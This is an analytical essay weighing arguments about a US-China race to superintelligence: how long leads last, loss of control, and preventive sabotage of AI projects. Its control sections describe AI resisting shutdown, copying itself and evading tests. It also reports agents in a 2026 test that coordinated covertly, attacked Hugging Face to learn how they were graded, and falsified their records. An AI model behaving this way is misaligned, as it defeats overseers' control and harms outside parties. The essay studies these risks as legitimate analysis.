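*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Electricity shows how slowly such technologies can bring change. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor achieved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Electric motors supplied about 5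 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly twenty years to supply more than half.

If AI spreads like this, being a few months ahead in models matters much less than using them quickly. Armies can also be slow to adopt new models. Graylin writes that the American military can take more than a year to certify a model for its most sensitive work, and cites reports that it planned operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. A Chinese company a few months behind the frontier would have had a much newer model than the one the planners used.

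But a government at war can drop its usual procedures, and some uses of AI need very little reorganisation. A country that could shut down its rival's forces by hacking wouldn't have to retrain its officers or reform its hospitals first. The argument about organisations is therefore much stronger against sudden economic dominance than against a sudden attack.

### Japan in the 1980s

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that a country's rise depends more on how widely it adopts *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity or computing, than on whether it dominates the newest and fastest-growing industries. These technologies keep improving and have uses in most industries. Adoption takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs, so Ding puts great weight on broad technical education.

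One of his cases is Japan. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, recalls that in the 1980s American policymakers feared that Japan would become the world's leading economic power through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japanese companies did overtake American ones in worldwide chip sales in 1986, and they drove most American firms out of memory chips. But Japan never overtook the United States as the leading economic power, which suggests that dominating new industries is not enough.

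It didn't, and Ding argues this was because the United States made better use of computers. Computers spread further through the American economy, including into industries that made no electronics, and American universities trained many more people who could program them. He tells a similar story about the late nineteenth century, when Germany dominated synthetic dyes but the United States became the leading industrial power by using machine tools in one industry after another.

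Slow adoption of computers can explain only part of Japan's stagnation, however. The country's share and property bubble burst in the early 1990s, and its working-age population began to shrink a few years later.

Ding's cases are good evidence that a country can lead in an important new industry without becoming the leading power. They are much weaker evidence about military dominance, because none of the technologies he studies would have let one great power disarm another. They also don't show that leads are always brief. The United States has been the largest economy for well over a century, so a country that adopts AI more widely than its rivals might stay ahead for a long time.

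### The costs of trying to win

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues that the attempt to win is already doing harm. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he traces American restrictions on chip exports to the beliefs that governments can control AI through the hardware it runs on, and that the United States can slow China by cutting off "choke point" technologies, which China can't easily get elsewhere. He adds that American officials now believe the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. He estimates that the restrictions have cost the semiconductor industry hundreds of billions of dollars. China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals.

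Triolo is most worried about Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing believed that American companies were using those chips to get close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't. The race also makes it harder for the two governments to agree on safety rules. Triolo points out that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

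Triolo says nobody can win, but most of his evidence shows only that racing is expensive and dangerous. A prize can be real even if competing for it ruins everyone, and a government that expected second place to be permanent would think hundreds of billions of dollars a small price to avoid it. His argument is strongest if the prize is imaginary, because the two countries would then be taking these risks for nothing.

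### Technology that does its own research

The best reply to all the historical comparisons is that AI, unlike generators, may come to do most of the work of designing better versions of itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI* that AI systems can already automate a major part of AI research and development, speeding up everyone who works on it. He bases this largely on the systems' skill at coding (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*).

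If AI replaced the researchers altogether, Ding's theory would be weaker. He thinks adoption depends on a large supply of engineers, which takes a country decades to train. A country that could run millions of AI engineers wouldn't have to wait for its universities to train people, and whoever had the most computing power would have the most engineers. Entrepreneurs could also build new companies around AI instead of persuading old ones to change, though regulators and customers might still slow the new companies down.

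Arbel and Tokson answer that a lead in self-improving AI would last only if improvement were exponential. They expect diminishing returns instead, and bottlenecks in hardware, industry and electricity, where China may have the advantage. (They exaggerate when they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid. It added roughly a third as much.)

Suppose a follower is always six months behind the leader on the same curve. The leader's relative advantage grows only if each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, as in Bostrom's equation. Exponential growth keeps the advantage constant. If capability doubles every year, for example, the leader is always 1.41 times as capable. If capability rises by the same amount each year, starting from zero, the advantage shrinks, and the leader is 1.33 times as capable after two years but only 1.05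 times after ten.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he agrees that models will become central to developing their successors. But he thinks that as developers apply more computing power and AI agents to a problem, more of the work will be wasted or repeated.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This early evidence suggests that the agents couldn't yet replace researchers. But they may not have to, because much of AI development consists of making code run faster or getting a higher score from the same computing power, and a computer can check both.

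### What would change each side's mind

The case that the race has no finish line would weaken if the leader's advantage, measured in months, grew over several generations of models, especially if a company kept its best models private and nobody else managed to reproduce them. It would also weaken if expert reviewers began to accept papers written by AI agents, if each doubling of capability came sooner than the last without a matching increase in chips, or if armies and large companies started using new models within weeks.

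Believers in a decisive advantage should change their minds if AI comes to do nearly all the research at the leading companies and rivals still match each advance within a few months. DeepSeek quickly matched OpenAI's o1, but that doesn't settle the question because people still did most of the research at both companies. Believers should also be less confident if companies run a hundred times as many AI researchers and progress hardly speeds up.

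Evidence that the race has no finish line is likely to build up slowly. Each lead that disappears makes that view more plausible, but only slightly if the lead didn't come during an intelligence explosion. A single country that used its lead to disarm its rivals would prove the opposing view right, but by then the rivals could do nothing about it.

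## The case that the winner would lose control of what it built

Unlike people who think the race has no finish line, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage. They argue that anyone who believes this has good reason not to race.

They start from two assumptions that they think every advocate of racing has to make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in military power, because other states could match a gradual rise or intervene before it went too far. It also requires a way to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate hasn't lost. The other assumption is that states care above all about their own survival and understand how superintelligence would affect it. Without that understanding, a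 government would have no motive to race.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the two assumptions together imply three dangers, and that a state would have to survive all three to win. They don't defend either assumption.

One danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The United States could escape this danger if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence meant, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but its size would make that hard. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to be careful.

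If the project survives, its makers may lose control of the system. If they keep control, the few people in charge will have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman therefore want a superintelligence to refuse illegal orders, as a good soldier would. They doubt that a hurried, secret project could determine which orders are illegal, or that any check on so much power would work.

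Building AI systems to refuse illegal orders, a proposed remedy for coups, makes the problem of control harder. Operators don't fully control a system that can refuse their orders, and they may be unable to overrule it if it misjudges what is legal. A system that always obeys is safer in that respect, but it's also what someone planning a coup would want.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that well-informed states would prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected others to.

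### Strong enough to defeat its makers

The central argument is that a system able to overwhelm China's armed forces could overwhelm America's too. If the system stopped obeying, the United States would be as defenseless against it as China. So the more decisive a victory a country expects from superintelligence, the worse it would be for that country to lose control of the system.

A hydrogen bomb can also destroy the country that made it, but it has no aims of its own and stays where its owner puts it. A superintelligence could act by itself, and Katzke and Futerman expect much of its military value to come from that autonomy.

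They also think the first assumption makes losing control more likely. To dominate the world, the winner's system must outclass other countries' armies and their nearly finished AI systems. That suggests very fast progress in the last stage of the race. Methods that controlled one model might fail on a model many times more capable, and the developers would have little time to invent new ones.

This argument has a gap, because being able to defeat someone is different from wanting to. The armies of most democracies could overthrow their governments, but they don't. Katzke and Futerman first say they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but later conclude that the racers' assumption implies a high probability. Their reasoning supports only the weaker conclusion that the probability is higher than if progress were slow.

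The makers also have advantages that a foreign enemy lacks. They own the computers, and they can retrain the model or test it before connecting it to anything important. A system might be able to defeat a foreign army with its owner's drones and missiles and be fairly harmless without them, but it can't win a war until someone gives it those weapons.

A government could instead ask AI to design better weapons and have people fire them. Then no AI system would need to be able to defeat a great power on its own. This is probably the best way to avoid the problem, but it still depends on trusting AI. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in a decade relies on billions of AI scientists working faster and better than human ones. People couldn't check all their designs at that speed, so a government would have to either slow them down or trust the designs unchecked.

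Kokotajlo's route to dominance also weakens the claim about speed, because the project gains its decisive lead during a takeoff lasting years. Katzke and Futerman think a gradual route is unlikely, because rivals would see the result coming and intervene, and because the technology would spread in the meantime. They may be right, but then their argument about control depends on what rivals do and how fast secrets leak.

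### A new risk in an old kind of race

Rendall and colleagues point out that two of the dangers of an AI race, being overtaken and provoking a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. Britain and Germany ran both risks when they built battleships before 1914, but neither had to worry that its battleships would act on their own. The danger of losing control of the weapon itself is new. An uncontrolled superintelligence might take the place at the top of the world hierarchy that the winning state had hoped to occupy.

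A superintelligence might disobey its developers partly because of reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for doing what they want. They can see what the model does, but they mostly don't know why it does it. Similarly, a pupil who loves mathematics and one who only wants good marks may hand in identical homework for years, and the teacher can't tell them apart until the marks stop. Testing before release is of limited help, because the best models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

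A system with the wrong aims could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. More resources would help a system achieve almost any aim, and being switched off would hinder it, so a capable system would have a reason to resist its operators. It might copy itself to other computers or talk people out of stopping it. The researcher Lukas Gloor suggested that it might even send its code to a weak foreign government and promise to help that government dominate the world. A government that was losing the race would be especially tempted to accept.

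Rendall and colleagues don't claim any of this is certain. In the 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are much more confident. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their conclusion. They argue that developers can't choose what AI systems end up wanting, because they grow the systems through training rather than design them part by part. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes. It gave them a taste for sugar and sex, but they later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. In the same way, a model trained to be helpful may acquire tastes that lead to helpfulness only while its options are limited.

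Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that the developers get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can't if the failure is a disobedient system strong enough to prevent a second try. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which both men co-wrote, adds that AI probably won't stay near human level for long. Go programs, for example, went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. MIRI expects human extinction if any country's researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

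The comparison with evolution is less exact than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires. Nobody could inspect humans partway through their evolution, notice the taste for sugar and correct it. AI developers can, to some extent, inspect a model during training and change how it is trained, and they can also use one model to examine another. But they would have to find the faults while they could still correct them, and a race gives them less time to do so.

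### Too slow to supervise

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, thinks that people would lose control of even a benign system. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) defines meaningful control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that people couldn't reliably do these things with a superintelligence, because it would outwit them if it resisted, and would think too fast and too deeply for them to follow even if it didn't. Competition would meanwhile push developers to delegate more and more to it.

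Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff have nearly seventeen days. If she takes an hour to read a report, it is two days out of date when she finishes. Her employees may be loyal, but they can't wait for her, so they find polite ways to manage without her. As Clark (2025) puts it in *Import AI 435*, the company would "route around" its boss. Aguirre concludes that advanced AI would absorb power instead of granting it, and that winning the race to build superintelligence would only determine which country released it.

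However, people do supervise organisations that act faster than they can. Shareholders vote once a year, and a parliament can control an army without approving every patrol. They set rules in advance, hire auditors and reserve a few large decisions for themselves. Developers could do something similar with AI auditors that run as fast as the system they watch. This would help only if the auditors were trustworthy, and if it weren't easier for two AI systems to cooperate with each other than with people.

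*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the danger comes from how much infrastructure a system controls, and that a superintelligence with little access could do little damage quickly. It would have to wait for physical experiments and for people to authorise its actions, and these delays would hold back a fast thinker more than a slow one. The paper acknowledges that its proposal can't stop a system that gets past the checks and acts before anyone responds.

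A race would widen that gap. A government that wants AI to win wars must connect it to weapons, communications and factories, and every pause for human approval gives an advantage to a rival whose system doesn't pause. Aguirre allows that people might control a superintelligence if they proved mathematically that its components behaved as intended and expanded its abilities gradually. He thinks the industry would have to reverse its priorities almost completely to do this.

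### What hurrying does to safety

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment research and to draw staff and money away from it. They think a race would also encourage secrecy, so that fewer outsiders could find a project's mistakes, and would make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and in a race the least cautious developer may decide for everyone. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising the danger and stopping. The chance that all ten stop is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so at least one will probably go ahead even though each is likely to stop.

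Racing can also weaken ordinary security. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in a podcast interview that security staff at leading AI companies assume China has already penetrated their networks. The companies avoid measures that might keep spies out because they would slow the work down. If a careful company's model is stolen, a less careful company then has it.

*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, points to a case at OpenAI. In August 2026 the company announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed such dangers. This is weak evidence about racing, since companies reorganise for many reasons and other staff may have taken over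 the work, but it does show how little a company's safety framework binds it.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, and some had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

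METR believes the agents' attack was mainly meant to find out how the test was marked, so that they could cheat. Agents joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated. One agent judged the attack malicious and did not take part.

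Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe have happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic. He thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, and wants every leading developer to act as if it had happened to them.

These incidents make it harder to take a developer's control for granted. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart and failed, and its records were slightly less reliable than they looked. Hundreds of the agents broke into another company just to get a good mark, the sort of behavior that theorists of power-seeking had predicted from apparently harmless goals.

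But the agents were far from superintelligent. Early on, they found a way to cheat but mistakenly held back because they believed the marking included a further check. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented that check. There is also no evidence that the agents wanted lasting power, and investigators could read most of their messages and reasoning afterwards. If a superintelligence escaped, its makers might not be able to investigate it.

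The cause of the behaviour is also unclear. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR has since called for deeper inquiries, including experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without that work, nobody can say how much of the behaviour came from hurried development.

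Amodei also fears that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He knows the technology well, but this is a forecast, and METR's findings neither confirm nor refute it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last one.

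### If alignment can be solved

Developers may learn to align superintelligence before they build it. In 2023, OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that they had no solution for controlling a superintelligence, a statement MIRI quotes in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. But today's models give researchers much more to work with. Amodei compares studying alignment in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

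If he is right, Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic about the problem, but it still matters how much time developers have. Solving the problem would also remove one of the strongest reasons not to race, because a winner that could reliably control its system would gain something worth having, and its rivals would have more to fear. Katzke and Futerman's third danger would grow too, since a reliably obedient system is more useful to someone who wants to seize power at home.

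### Careful leaders

Someone may build superintelligence whatever the United States does, and many Americans would prefer that the builder be a developer that takes safety seriously. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so they can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

This argument depends on the leader staying careful and on the rival being just as careless without a race. A leader with a rival close behind will be under pressure to drop its precautions, and the rival may be taking risks only because it's behind. Almost every developer also believes it is the careful one. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration, which wants American dominance in AI, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

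A leader can take some precautions without giving up much of its lead. Astral Codex Ten compares the small burden of safety advocates' concrete demands with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. A country that far ahead has no good excuse for ignoring them. But those demands don't include Amodei's extra year or two, which would set a leader back far more if it slowed down alone.

### Spending a lead on safety

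Aschenbrenner answers that a country should race so that it can slow down later. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. Amodei's point about bacteria suggests that a month of safety research on very advanced models may be worth more than a year of it on primitive ones, so a developer might sensibly save its time for the end.

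To pause for alignment work without losing its lead, the leader would need to know how far ahead it was. Suppose it believes it is six months ahead and the work will take four. It can do the work and still finish two months early. But if it is really only three months ahead, the same pause puts it a month behind. A leader that can't measure its lead will spend less time on alignment than its lead allows, especially if it agrees with Aschenbrenner that a few months could decide everything.

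Whether a lead leaves time for safety work also depends on how it was gained. If two countries would each reach the dangerous stage in five years, and one hurries and arrives in four, it has gained a year for safety work. If the other hurries too, both arrive in four years and neither has that extra year. A lead gained by slowing the rival, through withholding chips or preventing theft, avoids this problem as long as the rival doesn't respond by taking more risks.

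Rendall and colleagues also doubt the plan's assumptions that China wouldn't attack before the United States had finished, and that an American government with a decisive advantage would then put safety first.

Amodei would rather have developers slow down together, so that none has to give up its place. His company has promised to let outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, and he wants governments to require the same of its competitors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He says this would preserve the American lead. But if American companies slow down for a year and Chinese ones don't, China gets a year to catch up, so his plan needs either Chinese cooperation or a lead longer than the slowdown.

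Whoever solves alignment may have a reason to share the solution. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too. They think no country would want its rival to lose control of a superintelligence either. But a lock doesn't make a missile more destructive, whereas alignment would give a rival a superintelligence it could use. A government that fears Chinese domination more than an uncontrolled AI might keep the solution to itself.

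## The case that rivals would attack before anyone could win

A government capable of building and controlling superintelligence might still not win the race, because a rival could attack the project before it was complete. Katzke and Futerman counted this among the dangers a racing state would have to survive.

### Why a promise to be generous wouldn't help

Political scientists call an attack *preventive* when a state launches it because it expects its rival to be stronger later. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains how such attacks can be rational. War destroys lives and money, so two rivals can usually find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to agree is the *commitment problem*. A state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise to respect the settlement, because nobody will be able to enforce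 that promise later.

Suppose the United States and China are competing for something worth 100 points to each of them, such as influence over Asia. If they fight today, each expects to win half and lose 15 points in the fighting, which leaves each with 35. Splitting it evenly without a war would give each of them 50, so they should do that. But suppose an American AI project will finish next year, and China expects to hold only 10 points after that. The United States can promise to keep the even split, but next year it will have no reason to keep that promise. China fights now because it expects 35 points from fighting and only 10 from waiting. The United States also ends up with 35, although it would have been willing to keep 60 and leave China 40 if it could have made China believe the offer.

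Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) stresses the size and speed of the shift in power. A state that rises slowly can make concessions along the way. In the example, the United States could keep the peace by giving China 25 points today in a form the United States could never take back. It is hard to think of such a form, since a country that dominates the world can take back land, money and most other things.

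China's choice also depends on how much it would lose by fighting and how likely it thinks the project is to succeed. If it would lose more than 40 points in a war, perhaps because the war might turn nuclear, it does better to wait, even though waiting leaves it with only 10. If it puts the project's chance of success at *p*, and expects to keep its 50 points otherwise, waiting is worth 50 − 40*p*. That is less than the 35 it expects from attacking only if *p* is above 37.5 per cent. Fearon doubts that AI would shift power this far. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence.

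A leader could try to make its promise binding. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. This resembles the treaty-enforcing AI that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined. But China would have to inspect the system closely enough to trust it before the United States became dominant, and that much access would probably let China copy it.

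Governments have sometimes acted on the logic of preventive war. In 1914 leading German generals wanted to fight Russia before it finished rearming, which they expected by about 1917. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities, and the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action. But Johnson's advisers decided against a strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Americans chose to live with a Chinese bomb despite their overwhelming nuclear superiority, but they did not expect it to end American independence.

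### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect great powers to sabotage any foreign project that seems likely to give its owner dominance. They argue that if every government knows this, none will dare to bid openly for dominance. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

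A rival would have reason to sabotage a superintelligence project whether or not it expected the project's makers to keep control, because it would be at the makers' mercy if they did and in danger along with everyone else if they didn't. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even the makers' allies would worry about a loss of control.

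Under the proposal's escalation ladder, a worried government would start with espionage and covert interference. If the project continued, the government would move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that the ladder gives the target a chance to back down at each step. The ladder also lets the attacker find out whether mild measures work before trying severe ones.

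Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already exists in a rough form, because today's AI projects are easy to sabotage, but they think governments would have to work to keep it stable. They recommend that governments tell one another which projects would provoke them, and keep talking as the technology changes. They also want governments to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to avoid fortifying the sites in ways that a rival would see as preparation for a breakout. Eventually, they say, governments should let one another verify what their chips are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only for some years, until governments can replace it with a more verifiable arrangement.

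MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which removes the reason for attacking first. MAIM relies on the threat to attack first. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, therefore thinks it reverses the Cold War's logic. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he repeats a warning he gave in 2025 with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

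Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But they say critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Without agreed rules, they argue, frightened governments would attack anyway, and with less warning. This is a good reply if governments are already thinking about attacking, but Mazarr sees little sign that they are. Most reports he knows of suggest that Chinese experts expect gradual competition, in which applications and open-source models matter as much as the best model. In that case, announcing a doctrine of sabotage could give governments the idea of attacking.

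### What a rival could see

A country can see a nuclear attack coming on radar, but a project that is close to superintelligence may look much like one that isn't. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thinks governments would rely too much on counting chips, data centres and computing power. A better algorithm may matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph it. DeepSeek's R1 model needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

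If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, American analysts might conclude that it was close to superintelligence. The United States might then sabotage a harmless project and start a war. Analysts might also overlook a new model design, leaving the United States to do nothing until it was too late. Arnold thinks a government that fears permanent domination will consider it worse to miss a dangerous project than to attack a harmless one. Its rival knows this, and so has a reason to attack even sooner.

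Spies could help track a rival's progress, but a spy who can do that can also steal the rival's secrets, and the rival can't tell which he has come to do. The leading project also has a strong incentive to spread false reports that it is doing badly.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of every race to superintelligence. They are right, but a threat to sabotage dangerous projects still won't deter anyone who expects to hide one. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests that developing AGI faster could make relations more stable, because governments are most likely to misjudge one another in the ambiguous period before it arrives. That would help only if they could judge one another accurately afterwards, and by then one country might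 be dominant.

### When to attack

Even a government that could see everything in a rival's AI project would have to decide when the project had gone too far. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence, in which a launch is unmistakable. An AI developer can use what strategists call salami slicing, advancing in small steps that each seem too minor to justify a war.

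Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line at what they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no people involved. Abecassis thinks that is too late. A developer with thousands of AI programmers could switch them from ordinary software to AI research, and its rivals would have very little time to notice and respond. But an earlier red line would cover a lot of normal work, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it, in ways that even they don't foresee.

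Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis objects that this is circular. A government can't convincingly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect one. It could threaten the rival's other assets until the rival let inspectors in, but that looks like blackmail, which states usually resist.

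Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. If verbal warnings fail, they say, a small act of sabotage can show that the target has crossed a line.

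Vague threats work when both sides recognise an act as an outrage, such as blacking out a country, but nobody has a similar instinct about a training run. AI may also take over AI research gradually. If the human share of that work falls from a half to a tenth and then to a hundredth, there may never be a day when a rival's attack is clearly more justified than it was the day before.

A rival has both time and reason to attack only if progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If a project took a week to go from human level to superintelligence, its rivals would probably find out too late. If it took twenty years, they could catch up instead of attacking. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to respond. Bostrom and Kokotajlo thought a project might win at roughly that same speed.

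Abecassis wants much earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. His colleague Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in *Time* in 2023, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Such rules would be easier to enforce because satellites and inspectors can watch factories more easily than algorithms. But countries would have to postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI, and neither great power has shown much interest in that.

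### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Developers monitor training runs closely and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Physical sabotage may also do only partial damage. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both projects continued more slowly. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

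Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, that most AI companies have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A leader could protect itself against all this, but that would take time and money it needs for the race.

A follower may only want to delay the leader. If China is six months behind and its sabotage delays the United States by six months, China catches up. But the United States can sabotage China's project too, and if both are delayed by six months, the gap stays the same.

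Delay is less useful as a deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. If sabotage stopped nine attempts out of ten, a government that expected to dominate the world if it succeeded would still have a 10 per cent chance of doing so, and would lose some data centres if it failed. To discourage it, its rivals would have to stop nearly every attempt or threaten further punishment. Abecassis thinks they would probably need to threaten punishment, which makes a wider war more likely.

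Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat of attack would be useful even against a government determined to race. The government would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose a safer method than full automation if its rivals had threatened to attack projects that used full automation. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it wanted. They may well know its aims by then, but a fortified project is also harder to stop.

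### A target with nuclear weapons

China might hesitate to sabotage an American project because the United States could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. They suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American domination, which might never come, than nuclear war.

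Hendrycks and Khoja use this same American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If it has kept foreign governments from attacking the power grid, it should also make them wary of attacking a data centre that the American government considers vital.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect an attacker to begin with mild measures, and they say that MAIM doesn't require the target to know who attacked it. An anonymous attack would be less likely to provoke retaliation, but it would also be a poor warning, because the target wouldn't know which government had objected, or might blame an engineer for the damage. A government that wants its attack to serve as a warning has to let the target work out who was responsible, and then it risks retaliation.

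But nuclear weapons don't rule out an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think governments might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

### How likely an attack is

Delaney roughly estimates the odds, with China as the attacker and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it caused such a delay, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives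 MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working.

But the chance of a serious Chinese attack depends only on the first two figures, and comes to 42 per cent. That includes a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. On Delaney's numbers, an attack is much more likely than a successful deterrence regime, and about four in ten attacks lead to a confrontation that could become a world war. His figures are personal judgements, and he says that China might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin attacking.

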